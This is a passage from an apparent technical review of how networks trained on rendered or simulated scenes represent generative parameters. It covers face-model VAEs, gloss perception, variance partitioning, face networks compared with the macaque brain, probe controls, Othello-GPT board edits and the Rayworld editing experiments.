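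Han and colleagues then fitted linear maps in both directions between the 20 parameters and the VAE's code. For convolutional networks, the parameters explained about 96% of the variance in the code. A code of 20 numbers explained 96% of the variance in the parameters, and a code of 200 explained 99%. They also estimated the parameters of 2,000 new faces from the code, and the face model closely redrew the faces from these estimates.

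Individual numbers in the code mixed shape and appearance in different proportions. Han and colleagues varied the three numbers most related to shape, which mainly changed the face's shape, and the three most related to appearance, which mainly changed its grey levels. They had drawn the face model's parameters from independent Gaussians. If each parameter is divided by its standard deviation, the distribution is the same in every direction, so the VAE could not have learned from the images which directions were the face model's axes.

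The impossibility theorem allows curved codes as well as rotated ones, so the nearly linear relation is notable. It may have arisen because the images themselves are close to linear in the parameters. In the face model, the grey levels before warping are an exact linear function of the appearance parameters, and small warps change an image almost linearly. Han and colleagues did not report how well a linear fit from raw pixels would have done, so it is unclear how much of the 96% to credit to the network.

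Work on monkeys inspired the comparison. In 2017, Chang and Tsao found that neurons in face-selective brain areas respond linearly to the parameters of such a face model. Han and colleagues suggested that future work could fit a face model to an already trained generator, which is roughly what StyleRig did two years later.

### Gloss, and the errors people make

Gloss is a harder test, since the highlights on a surface depend on its shape and lighting as well as its material. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces. Each surface was either glossy or matte, had a random colour and depth of relief, and was lit by one of six natural environments. They chose the scenes so that gloss could not easily be read from the raw pixels, so the doubt about the face experiment does not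 apply here.

They trained ten VAEs with ten-number codes on the images alone, and ten other networks, each with a layer of ten numbers just before the output, to classify the surfaces as glossy or matte. A linear classifier could tell glossy from matte with 99.3% accuracy from the VAEs' codes and 99.4% from the supervised networks' layers. The surroundings and the depth of relief could be read more accurately from the VAEs' codes than from the supervised networks' layers. No single number in a code did nearly as well as all ten together, so the codes represented these factors across several numbers rather than one number per factor.

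Storrs and colleagues were mostly interested in whether networks misjudge gloss the way people do. They rendered 50 new surfaces, ranging from nearly matte to nearly mirror-like, and 20 people rated how glossy each looked. The distance of a VAE's code from the boundary between glossy and matte explained 84% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 40% for the supervised networks. It also predicted the ratings better than the true reflectance did. So the VAEs, which had separated the factors imperfectly, made errors similar to people's, while the supervised networks, which were trained on the correct answers, did not.

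This comparison is not entirely even, because the supervised networks were trained only to choose between two answers, and that training did not reward them for arranging intermediate surfaces in order. But it does show that two codes can recover the true factor equally well and still differ greatly in how well they model human vision.

Five years later, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), a group that included Storrs and Fleming, found a simpler way to predict people's judgements. For *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, they rendered 36 shapes under 36 lightings, with three viewpoints for each combination, and collected ratings of the 3,888 images from 295 people. The average ratings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but people agreed closely with each other. A network with a single filter, trained on the ratings, reached a correlation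 of 0.65 with people's judgements, higher than that of any network trained on true reflectance. The best of these had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values but less than 0.5 with people's judgements.

Human errors about gloss may therefore come from a simple calculation rather than from an attempt to work out the material, shape and light behind an image. This weakens the interpretation that the shared errors in the 2021 result are evidence that brains and VAEs separate the factors in the same way. It doesn't refute that interpretation, because Morimoto and colleagues trained their tiny network on human ratings, whereas the VAEs had never seen any.

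The clean separation in the 2021 study may also have depended on its simple scenes. *Towards latent representations of gloss in complex stimuli using unsupervised learning* (Guerrero-Viu, Serrano and colleagues, 2023) used realistic shapes and more than 300 measured materials. The codes grouped the images by shape first and then by lighting, and gloss followed a reasonable order only among images with the same shape and lighting.

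Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025), in *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, got around this by giving the decoder the object's shape, as a map of surface directions, so the code did not need to store it. They trained a modified VAE on 98,550 renders of 30 objects with 365 materials under nine lighting conditions. Without any labels, the six numbers in its code came to encode hue (two numbers), lighting (two), lightness and gloss (one each). The supplied shape is an explicit inductive bias of the sort the impossibility theorem requires. Because the shape was supplied, the network did not discover by itself that shape and material are separate factors.

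### Imposing the parameters

A network can be given a readable code without having to discover the factors itself. *SimVAE* (Srivastava, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2019) first trains a decoder to turn a simulator's parameters into the simulator's output, then trains an encoder to find, for each output, the numbers from which the decoder reproduces it. The encoder never receives the parameters, but the decoder has already fixed what each number means. The code's resemblance to the simulator is therefore no evidence of what a network would learn on its own.

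The method is a useful check on the disentanglement scores because the right answer is built in. On dSprites its mutual information gap was only 0.32, within the range of 0 to 0.4 that Locatello and colleagues found for methods without supervision. Srivastava and colleagues looked at how much information each number in the code carried about each factor, and found almost no mixing. The score was low because the encoder estimated the right factors inaccurately, and the mutual information gap doesn't distinguish this from a mixed code.

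A perfect code can also get a low score. One of their simulators draws a box that has to stay inside the picture, so wide boxes can't lie far to the right. This makes width and position correlated, and even the simulator's true parameters score only 0.82. A method that forced the numbers in its code to be independent could not match the true parameters.

Other simulators give the same output for different parameters. One draws the same four-cornered shape whatever the order of the corners, and the score was zero although the redrawn shapes looked right. Another simulates an electrical circuit with a resistance R, an inductance L and a capacitance C. Dividing R and L by some number and multiplying C by the same number leaves the circuit's response unchanged. The encoder's values for R, L and C had no fixed relation to the ones the simulator had used. But the response determines the resonant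 frequency, 1/(2π√(LC)), and the quality factor, √(L/C)/R, which describes how sharp the resonance is. Srivastava and colleagues computed these two quantities from the encoder's values, and the results matched the true values with an R² of 0.99 and 0.97.

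## What do rendered images show about recognition networks?

An experimenter can study a trained recognition network by showing it renders in which only one scene parameter changes, such as the angle of a chair. The network may label every picture "chair", which reveals little about how it represents the angle, so the experimenter has to examine its internal layers.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an experimenter renders a disc at two distances and two brightnesses, and records a single activation:

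| | Dark disc | Bright disc | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 metres | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The four activations average 4. Distance raises or lowers the activation by 3, a variance of 9. Brightness raises or lowers it by 1, a variance of 1. Adding both effects to the average gives a prediction of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 for the near, bright disc, but its activation is 9. The prediction is off by 1 in each of the four cells, so the remainder also has a variance of 1. The total variance is 11, of which distance accounts for 82% and brightness and the remainder for 9% each.

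Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, did this for whole layers and any number of parameters:

```
F(θ)   = F₁(θ₁) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ)
var(F) = var(F₁) + … + var(F_N) + var(Δ)
```

F(θ) is the list of activations for scene parameters θ, minus the average over all images. F_k(θ_k) is the average of F over all images whose k-th parameter has the value θ_k, and Δ is what remains of F after subtracting every F_k. The experimenter renders every combination of the parameters, which makes these terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of F.

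In the disc example, the remainder arises because brightness matters only when the disc is near. If the remainder is small, a given change to one parameter moves the activations by nearly the same vector whatever the other parameters are, as it would in a code that is linear in the scene parameters.

The shares also depend on the experimenter's choices. If the disc had moved only from 4 to 5 metres, distance would probably have accounted for less of the variance. The information can also be present when the share is small. A probe can read a property that accounts for 1% of the variance if nothing else varies much along the same direction.

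### Chairs, cars and three object networks

Aubry and Russell studied AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet classification contest, and a later VGG network, both trained to name objects. They also studied Places, which has AlexNet's architecture but was trained to classify scenes. They rendered about 2,900 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. In separate experiments, they turned each model to 36 angles, moved it to 36 positions in the picture, and drew it at 40 sizes. In the table, "view" is the average effect of these three kinds of change, and "style" is the effect of which particular chair or car the picture shows.

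| Network and layer | View | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional stage | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| VGG, last convolutional stage | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG, first fully connected layer | 16.4% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| VGG, second fully connected layer | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

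In later layers, view accounts for less of the variance and style for more, which suits networks that have to classify objects seen from any side. The share that neither explains separately also shrinks, so the later layers come closer to simply adding the effects of view and style. Places showed the same trends, but colour had a larger effect. When Aubry and Russell varied the background colour, it accounted for 35% of the variance in the last layer they studied in Places and 14% in the other two networks. They suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object.

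The renders had matte surfaces and looked quite unlike the networks' training photographs, so Aubry and Russell repeated the analysis on ETH-80, a set of photographs showing 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. The share of rotation fell from 35% to 30% between AlexNet's last convolutional stage and its second fully connected layer, while the share of style rose from 22% to 31%. These trends were the same as with the renders, but weaker.

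Aubry and Russell also matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to the renders with the most similar activations. With activations from the last convolutional stage, the matched render faced the right way, to within 20 degrees, for 60% of the photographs, but with the second fully connected layer this fell to 26%. They conclude that the higher layers represent orientation less well. However, the match depended on all the activations together. Where style accounts for most of the variance, the most similar render will tend to be a similar chair, even if it faces another way. A probe trained to predict orientation from the same activations might have done much better.

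### A face network shown laser-scanned heads

Such a readout worked well in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018). The network had learned to identify people by training on 5.7 million photographs of about 58,000 people, and it represents each image as 512 numbers. Hill and colleagues rendered 140 laser-scanned heads from five viewpoints, ranging from frontal to 60 degrees to one side, and lit each view once with even, ambient light and once with a spotlight.

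The network was trained to give all pictures of one person similar descriptions, so it could have discarded viewpoint and lighting. But a linear readout of these 512-number descriptions estimated the viewpoint with an average error of 6.3 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always answering "30 degrees". The readout also identified the lighting in 95% of the images and the person's gender in 98%. As with other probes, the lighting may have been just as easy to read from the pixels.

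To see how these properties are arranged, Hill and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that places images with similar descriptions close together on a flat map. The map had a male and a female region. Within each region, the images of each person formed a cluster, which split into two smaller clusters by lighting. Within these smaller clusters, the images were ordered by viewpoint.

A t-SNE map can distort distances, especially large ones, so it is weak evidence for an exact hierarchy. But Hill and colleagues also compared pairs of images directly, using the 512 numbers for each image, and found that changing the person reduced similarity far more than changing the viewpoint or lighting. It is less certain that illumination ranks above viewpoint, since that order may reflect the choice of two very different lightings and five viewpoints that were fairly close together.

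Hill and colleagues' experiment with caricatures shows how much such a hierarchy can depend on the images. They took heads from a morphable model and rendered each one with its differences from the average face scaled to 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 125%. At 125% the face is a caricature, and at 25% it is nearly average and keeps only a trace of the person.

Faces with weak identities formed clusters that mixed people of the same gender, under the same lighting and from the same viewpoint, instead of one cluster per person as before. So identity ranked above lighting for the original heads because they differed enough from one another. The same network might have produced a different hierarchy for a set of close relatives.

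Caricatures were easier for the network to identify than the original faces. Exaggeration made the network's descriptions of different people less alike, while its description of each caricature stayed very similar to that of the original face. People also recognise good caricatures, even though the shapes are wrong.

### Finding the features behind a decision

A morphable model has many parameters for shape and colour, and varying them one at a time would be slow. Reverse correlation varies them all at random and works backwards from the responses. Let s_k be the value of feature k in a random face, measured from its average, and r the network's response, also measured from its average. If the features vary independently, the weight of each one in a linear regression is

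```
b_k = mean(s_k · r) / mean(s_k²)
```

Suppose a response rises by 2 for every millimetre of jaw width and does not depend on the nose. In the rendered faces, long and short noses occur equally often with wide jaws, so the average of nose length times response tends to zero, and the weight for jaw width is 2. In photographs, jaw width might correlate with skin tone or camera angle, and this simple formula would wrongly attribute part of the response to those features.

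Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, used random faces of this kind to study a ten-layer network they had trained to recognise 2,000 artificial people. The training renders varied in age, expression, pose and lighting. The network correctly identified more than 99.9% of new renders. They then made thousands of random changes to the faces of two of these people, altering either the 3D shape or the texture (the pattern of colour on the skin).

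The network still recognised every face after moderate changes in shape, but changes in texture reduced its performance by about 55%. Even when Xu and colleagues changed the shapes so much that the faces became grotesque, the network recognised 97% of one person's faces and 94% of the other's. People see the moderate changes in shape as slightly different people, and the changes in texture as the same person. The same amount of noise may not alter a picture equally in both cases, but this cannot explain why the network is more sensitive to texture and people are more sensitive to shape.

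The training images probably explain this result. Each artificial person always appeared with the same characteristic shape and texture, so the network could identify everyone by texture alone. The test images paired shape and texture in the same way, so the network's near-perfect score could not show whether it relied on texture alone. The disc network in the first section had the same problem with distance and apparent size, and the solution in both cases was to vary the two properties separately.

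Xu and colleagues located the features using mutual information instead of regression weights. Here, mutual information measures how much can be learned about the strength of the network's response from a point on the face. For one person, the response depended on the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and on the colours around the mouth. For the other, it depended on the shape of the cheeks and the colours of the forehead. These features were the same from all five viewpoints. Shape could therefore affect the strength of a response even though it rarely changed the network's answer.

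### Do networks that match people use the same features?

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared the features that people and networks use. Fourteen people saw sets of six random rendered faces, chose from memory the face most like a particular colleague, and rated the likeness. They did this for four colleagues, with 1,800 trials each. Daube and colleagues also trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about 3 million renders. Three learned to tell people apart, and one of these also classified properties such as age and viewing angle. The fourth, an autoencoder, learned to redraw each picture, and the fifth, a view-invariant autoencoder, learned to draw the face from the front whatever its pose.

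Daube and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the ratings from each network's most compressed layer. The view-invariant autoencoder's layer predicted them best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder's. Both did about as well as the faces' true shape parameters, and the three other networks did worse. Texture parameters could not predict the ratings.

Daube and colleagues then measured how much information about people's ratings was shared by a network's prediction and a prediction from the true 3D shape. This overlap grew as the networks' predictions improved. Adding the shape parameters to the activations of either autoencoder did not improve its predictions, so its compressed layer already contained the shape information that helped predict the ratings.

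A network could hardly predict these ratings well without such an overlap. The true shape predicted them about as well as any network did, and texture did not predict them at all, so an accurate prediction almost has to contain information about shape. The linear prediction was also fitted to people's ratings, so it selected whatever in the layer helped to match them, which the network may not have used for its own task. Xu and colleagues' network, by contrast, gave its own answers, which depended mostly on texture.

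Daube and colleagues also predicted the ratings from the first 512 principal components of the pixels, and this much simpler method did almost as well as the autoencoders. They could read the positions of points on the 3D face from these components about as accurately as from the autoencoders. So this experiment gives little reason to think that the autoencoders had computed 3D shape beyond what the image already contained. Random faces can also fail to distinguish between models, because many models predict judgements of them well. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, found no significant difference in how well six networks trained on different tasks predicted judgements of random frontal renders.

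### A network that inverts a renderer, and the macaque brain

A renderer can also supply the training target. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) trained a network to invert a 3D face renderer in a single pass. The network's last layer estimates 400 numbers for shape and skin colour, as well as head pose and light direction. They compared the network with the face-processing areas of the macaque brain to find out whether the brain works more like this network or like one trained to identify people.

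In earlier recordings, Freiwald and Tsao had shown macaques 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses. Neurons in the middle face areas (ML and MF) responded mostly to pose. Those in the next area, AL, gave similar responses to mirror-image poses, such as left and right profiles. Those in the last area, AM, responded to the person largely regardless of pose.

For each of three brain areas, Yildirim and colleagues correlated the neurons' responses to every pair of photographs and arranged the results in a table. They described each table as a weighted sum of three ideal patterns, in which responses are alike for the same pose, for mirror-image poses, or for the same person. This gave nine weights in total. The corresponding weights from three layers of the inverse-rendering network had a correlation of 0.96 with the brain's. For a VGG network trained to identify people, the correlation was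 only 0.36, mainly because its layers depended too little on pose.

A correlation of 0.96 between nine summary numbers is much easier to achieve than accurate predictions of how neurons respond to each photograph. When Yildirim and colleagues compared the tables directly, each of the three layers still matched its own brain area best, and no layer of the VGG network matched AL best. They also varied the architecture and the training. A network with the same encoder that learned to redraw images did not produce the full pattern. This is better evidence that the training target matters than the comparison with VGG, because VGG also differed in other ways.

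Yildirim and colleagues also tested people and the network on a well-known illusion, in which a hollow mask lit from above looks like an ordinary face lit from below. The illusion is possible because a matte surface and its inside-out version can look the same when the lighting is unknown. The researchers rendered faces whose relief went gradually from normal to flat to hollow, and asked people where the light came from. Because the true light direction was known, they could see that the network and people made similar errors. The network had learned only from normal faces, so its training favoured a face that bulges outwards, and it estimated a light direction consistent with that shape. The researchers acknowledge that another network trained to estimate the lighting might make these errors too.

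Other work supports part of their argument about the brain. In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) repeated four macaque experiments on networks trained for classification. The higher layers matched AM reasonably well, but no single layer matched all the properties of the middle area ML. In one face network, layers 3 and 5 best reproduced ML's dependence on pose, while layer 1 came closest to its preference for face shape over appearance. Raman and Hosoya did not test a network trained to invert a renderer, so their results can't show that one would do better.

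Learning to classify objects is a simpler explanation for the responses to mirror-image poses than learning to invert a renderer. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) tested AlexNet, which had been trained to classify ordinary objects, on images of objects rendered from nine viewpoints. They measured how well the differences between the network's responses to these views were preserved when left and right were swapped, with a score of 1 meaning perfect symmetry. For faces and chairs, the score rose from below 0.1 in the convolutional layers to above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. An untrained copy of the network showed no such jump.

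Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the symmetry in two steps. Many objects have matching left and right halves, and learning to classify them leads the convolutional layers to respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored grid of activations. The first fully connected layer then combines activations from across the picture and discards their positions. For example, if one row of the grid is (0, 3, 1) for a left profile and (1, 3, 0) for a right profile, both rows have the same average. When the researchers replaced this layer with a plain average over positions, the symmetry was very similar.

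They found the same symmetry in a VGG network trained to identify faces, although Yildirim and colleagues, using a different measure, had found no layer like AL in theirs. The symmetry score depends on the pattern of differences between views and not on their size, so it can be high in a layer where the views differ only slightly, whereas in AL they differ a good deal. Mirror symmetry alone is therefore poor evidence that a network or a brain inverts a renderer, and Yildirim and colleagues' case rests more on how the three patterns change from one stage to the next.

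The symmetry was absent from a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers. Most large image encoders are now vision transformers, so the findings about viewpoint from rendered chairs and heads in AlexNet and its successors may not hold for them. The same renders can be used to test these encoders.

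## If a simulator's state can be read from a network, does the network use it?

An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a property, such as the viewpoint of a face, but later layers may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network computes x + y at location A, copies z to location B, and then adds the two results. If the activations at A also happen to correlate with z, a probe could read z there, even though the network uses only the copy at B to compute its output.

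We can test which values the network uses from A by changing the activations there. We can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at A with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If A supplies only x + y, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If A also supplied z, the output would be 4 + 5 + 6 = 15.

### Controls for an accurate probe

Some probes are accurate because they are flexible enough to learn the task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained new probes to predict these tags. Random tags follow no rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

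A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher.

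Selectivity depends on both the activations and the probe. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but less selective, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

Random labels are a less useful check on probes for rendered scenes than for words. A probe that has memorised a word's random label can use it again when the word recurs, but scenes with continuous positions almost never recur, so even a very flexible probe would score at chance on random labels for new scenes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks trained on symbolic sequences. Its probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed at the baseline, which was 50% for one task, while probes trained on the correct labels for that task reached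 almost 100%. A gap like this shows that the property is in the activations, but it may have been just as easy to read from the input.

An experimenter can train the same probe on two other baselines, the raw input and the network before training, whose random weights mix the input without discarding much of it. If the probe is as accurate on either as on the trained network, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned to compute the property.

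### Othello-GPT

The editing test for networks of this kind began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 or D6. The network had to predict the next move, and never received the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. It can't just have memorised games, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made only 0.02% illegal predictions.

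Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong on the trained network's best layer, compared with at least 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit, because they still fitted the old board, and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edits also worked on positions that could not have appeared in training.

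The linear probes had failed because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. The best linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move if m = cp is 1. If a network encodes m and p, the colour can be computed from them as c = mp, but a linear probe can't multiply m by p. With the new labels, adding a probe's direction to the activations edited the board as well as gradient descent had, leaving an average of 0.10 errors.

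Nanda and colleagues also found that the board representation does not fully explain how the network predicts legal moves. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors. A successful edit therefore shows that the network can use the edited representation, but other computations may normally produce the same answer.

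### The same network in two worlds

Othello's board has discrete squares and exact rules, so it is unclear whether the result extends to scenes. Brodjian and colleagues compared Othello with Rayworld, their flat world of two moving discs seen along a fan of rays. They used the same eight-block transformer for both, changing only the input and output layers. They also varied Othello by relaxing the rule for placing discs, stopping discs from changing colour, or both. They varied Rayworld by using fewer rays or making discs vanish for several frames.

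Each test in Othello changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves. Each test in Rayworld moved one disc to a random position and left both velocities unchanged. The simulator then advanced the edited state by one step and produced the correct next output.

The corresponding edit to the network changes its activations z so that they match the edited state s\*. Brodjian and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

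```
pseudoinverse injection:  z* = z + α W⁺ (s* − (W z + b))
gradient steering:        z ← z − η ∇_z L(f(z), s*),  100 times
inverse map:              z* = g(s*)
```

Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe, Wz + b, where z is the network's activations. The pseudoinverse W⁺ converts a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in the activations that produces it. If the probe's reading for a disc's position is 2 metres and the target is 5, an injection with α = 1 changes the reading to exactly 5. Gradient steering, the method from Othello-GPT, uses a probe f with a hidden layer and changes the activations in steps of size η to reduce the loss L, the mismatch between the probe's reading and the target.

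The inverse map g is a small network trained to predict activations from the simulator's state, the reverse of what a probe does. Its output completely replaces the old activations at one layer. StyleRig's editing network, an earlier learned map into a latent code, was trained with losses that rewarded successful edits. Because g is trained only on ordinary pairs of states and activations, its edits are a fairer test of what the network being tested already does.

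### Scoring an edit

Let d_new be the distance from the edited prediction to the simulator's output after the edit, and d_old the distance to the output that would have followed without it. Both count only the rays, or the squares in Othello, that the edit should affect. The two scores are

```
Edit Index    = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)
Edit Fidelity = 1 − error after the edit / error without the edit
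```

where both errors compare the network's whole prediction with the simulator's edited output. Suppose a disc moves off a ray, whose brightness should fall from 0.8 to 0, and the edited network predicts 0.2. Then d_old is 0.6 and d_new is 0.2, so the Edit Index is +0.5. If a neighbouring ray correctly stays dark and the frame has only these two rays, the Edit Fidelity is 0.75. If the edit also brightens that neighbour to 0.6, the Edit Index is still +0.5, but the Edit Fidelity drops to 0.21.

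Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25. They tried each method at several layers and step sizes and report the highest Edit Index among the settings that did not make the whole prediction worse.

### Readable states that do not respond to edits

The first three number columns in this table give the score of a linear probe, where 0 is no better than ignoring the network and 1 is perfect. The last three give the Edit Index.

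| World | Probe on raw input | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained network | Injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, easier placement | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, easier placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
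| Othello, no colour changes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.738 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, vanishing discs | 0.216 | 0.608 | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.329 | 0.883 | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

In standard Othello, every editing method worked. Editing worked worst in the version with the ordinary placement rule but no colour changes, even though the probe was perfect there. In that version every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can read the colour from whether the square is occupied, even in an untrained network. The training games also contain no evidence of which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour, so the network could not have learned the correct response to the edit.

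In the version with easier placement and no colour changes, the probe scored 0.988 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. It also scored 0.988 on the list of moves, because each disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. Comparing with the untrained network alone would have suggested that training taught the network to compute the board, so both baselines are necessary. Legal moves in this version still depend on colour, but the edits failed. An inverse map trained only on positions after move 20 succeeded, with an Edit Index of +0.86. It also worked at nearby even-numbered steps but failed at odd-numbered ones, where the other player moves. The network can therefore respond to an edited board, but the right edit depends on whose turn it is.

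In standard Rayworld, injection could make the linear probe read the new position exactly without moving the disc in the predicted frame. The probe scores also prove little here, because a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.973 on the trained network and 0.945 on the untrained one. The difference was below 0.03 in all but one of the main versions of Rayworld. It was larger in the version where discs vanish (0.979 and 0.870), because the position of a hidden disc has to come from earlier frames.

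A probe can pass these controls and still find something the network doesn't use. In another version of Rayworld, each disc is brightest at its centre and fades smoothly towards its edge. The linear probe scored 0.152 on the raw frames, 0.615 on the untrained network and 0.962 on the trained one. Training made position easier to read, but injection and gradient steering still reached only −0.09 and −0.19.

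The edits also failed when Brodjian and colleagues steered along the direction in which the activations move when the disc moves, which a probe's weights need not match. They measured this direction from the data in standard Rayworld and steered at one layer, or at that layer and every later one. The best Edit Index was −0.02. The different output formats of the two worlds don't explain the failure either, because a network that read and predicted 8-ray frames as whole tokens, as the Othello network does with moves, gave the same pattern.

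*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of one transformer trained on several versions of Othello, notes that a world model is commonly defined as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state behind the data. The Rayworld networks nearly meet this definition, but the failed edits to them suggest that it is too weak for anyone who wants to know how a network makes its predictions.

### What the Rayworld network seems to compute

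In standard Othello, edits made with the inverse map work only after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks. Brodjian and colleagues checked this by preventing later blocks from reading earlier moves. The network's loss barely changed when they did this in the last two blocks, but it rose much more when they started from the fifth block or earlier. The network therefore seems to assemble the board by the fifth block and then compute the legal moves from it.

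Hazineh and colleagues found that probes could read the board accurately from late layers of Othello networks, but editing those layers had little effect. One possible reason is that the network had already used the board to choose its moves by then.

The Rayworld network has no such stage. The Edit Index of the inverse map rises gradually, from −0.23 before the first block to +0.59 after the sixth. Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations from each stage straight to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after three blocks, and most of the frame appeared after five. They suggest that the network shifts its recent frames and then refines the result, without forming a two-dimensional map of the discs. If so, the inverse map works by writing a partly finished picture into the activations.

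Edits that specify a disc by its appearance support this idea. In the 8-ray version, Brodjian and colleagues replaced the exact position with categories for how many rays the disc covers and where they lie, and the Edit Index of gradient steering rose from −0.07 to +0.46. An evenly spaced grid of positions also raised it, to between +0.35 and +0.39, so part of the gain came from using categories. The probe read the grid cells much less accurately than the exact positions, so better readability does not explain the grid's gain.

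It is unclear how much of the inverse map's success is due to the transformer. In one control, Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network, the same size as the inverse map, to draw frames directly from the simulator's state. Its frames had an Edit Index of +0.61 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.66, almost the same as the inverse map's +0.59 and 0.66. The inverse map may therefore do much of the drawing itself, with the transformer only displaying the result. Its success shows that the simulator's state can control the output, but not that the transformer computes with that state.

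### The least a predictor has to remember

Brodjian and colleagues explain the contrast between the two worlds with the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Two histories belong to the same causal state if

```
P(future | history 1, inputs) = P(future | history 2, inputs)
for every possible sequence of future inputs
```

An input here is something set from outside, such as the position of the camera. Suppose a disc in the picture could be either small and nearby or larger and farther away, and moving the camera sideways has revealed which it is. If the camera may move again, a good predictor has to keep the disc's distance, because a nearer disc would shift more in the picture. The predictor can discard the distance only if the camera and disc will both stay still, since the picture will then never change.

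The simulator's state and the future inputs are enough to predict future outputs as well as possible, so the causal state is either the same as the simulator's state or coarser. In Othello without colour changes, for example, a disc's colour doesn't help prediction once its square is known. Under the standard rules, many different games can lead to the same board, and the legal moves depend only on that board and whose turn it is. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that few simpler summaries predict equally well. In Rayworld, the frames already show most of what matters and the discs move at constant speed, so there is less need to compute an explicit state.

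This account seems incomplete, because a causal state specifies which information a predictor must keep, but editing also depends on how the network stores it. For example, several recent frames can contain the same information as a list of positions and velocities. In another version of Rayworld, five observers around the arena together determined the positions much more precisely, so a good predictor could discard less about them. Injection and gradient steering still failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that the same five views appear in every frame, so the network never has to prepare for an unfamiliar one.

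### Hiding the next viewpoint

They tested this explanation by changing the viewpoint from frame to frame. The network had to process the current frame before receiving the next viewpoint, then predict the next frame using only that viewpoint and the activations it had already computed for the current frame. Those activations therefore had to contain enough information to draw the scene from any viewpoint.

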